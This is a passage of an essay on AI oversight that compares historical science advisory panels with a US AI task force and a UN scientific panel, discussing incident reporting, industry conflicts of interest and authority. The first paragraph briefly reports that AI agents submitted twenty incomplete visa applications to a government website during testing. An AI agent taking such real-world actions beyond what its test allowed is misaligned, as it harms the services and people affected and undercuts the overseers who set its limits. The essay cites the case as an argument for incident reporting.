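One argument for a panel is that outsiders may ask for evidence that nobody inside has an interest in collecting. Incident reports are a current example. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that, under the task force's charter, members will consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes a case that Clayton used to argue for such a requirement, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. Like the photographs that Land's group wanted, such reports would be useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small.

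Clayton also wants a candid exchange with companies and worries about holding them back. A company that fears punishment may report as little as it can. Aviation has partly solved this problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Incident reports are also limited to what somebody noticed.

Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not explained how it secures and demonstrates its independence. The General Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts of interest throughout their term. This helps readers spot possible bias but does not remove the conflicts. Eisenhower's panels also had members with interests or firm views. A panel with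 no ties to the industry would contain few people who had worked on an advanced model. It seems better to accept some members with industry ties, keep them from controlling the text, and let outsiders check the evidence.

A panel also needs someone who wants its advice. The United States objected to the UN panel, and an American representative said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. The country with most of the world's AI computing power is therefore the least likely to act on the panel's findings. On 23 November 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). WAM's *UN chief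 urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that he wanted countries to share lessons from serious incidents and to be able to test AI for themselves.

Temporary panels can work alongside permanent institutes with their own laboratories, though some critics would rather put the effort into the institutes than into part-time experts who leave after a few months. The National Research Council's committee would probably have sympathised with those critics. In 1954, however, the CIA, a permanent agency, did not want the U-2 until a temporary panel changed its mind. An institute that tests only what companies offer it may likewise need an outsider to tell a president that it should see more.

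Trump's science advisers serve a president, as Killian's panel did, but he cannot just order AI companies to follow their advice. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force had no durable strategy with authority from Congress. Clayton has said that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing by AI companies, and they can do so under existing law after harm has occurred. Killian's panel had no statute behind it either, but the government that asked for its advice owned the bombers, missiles and files.
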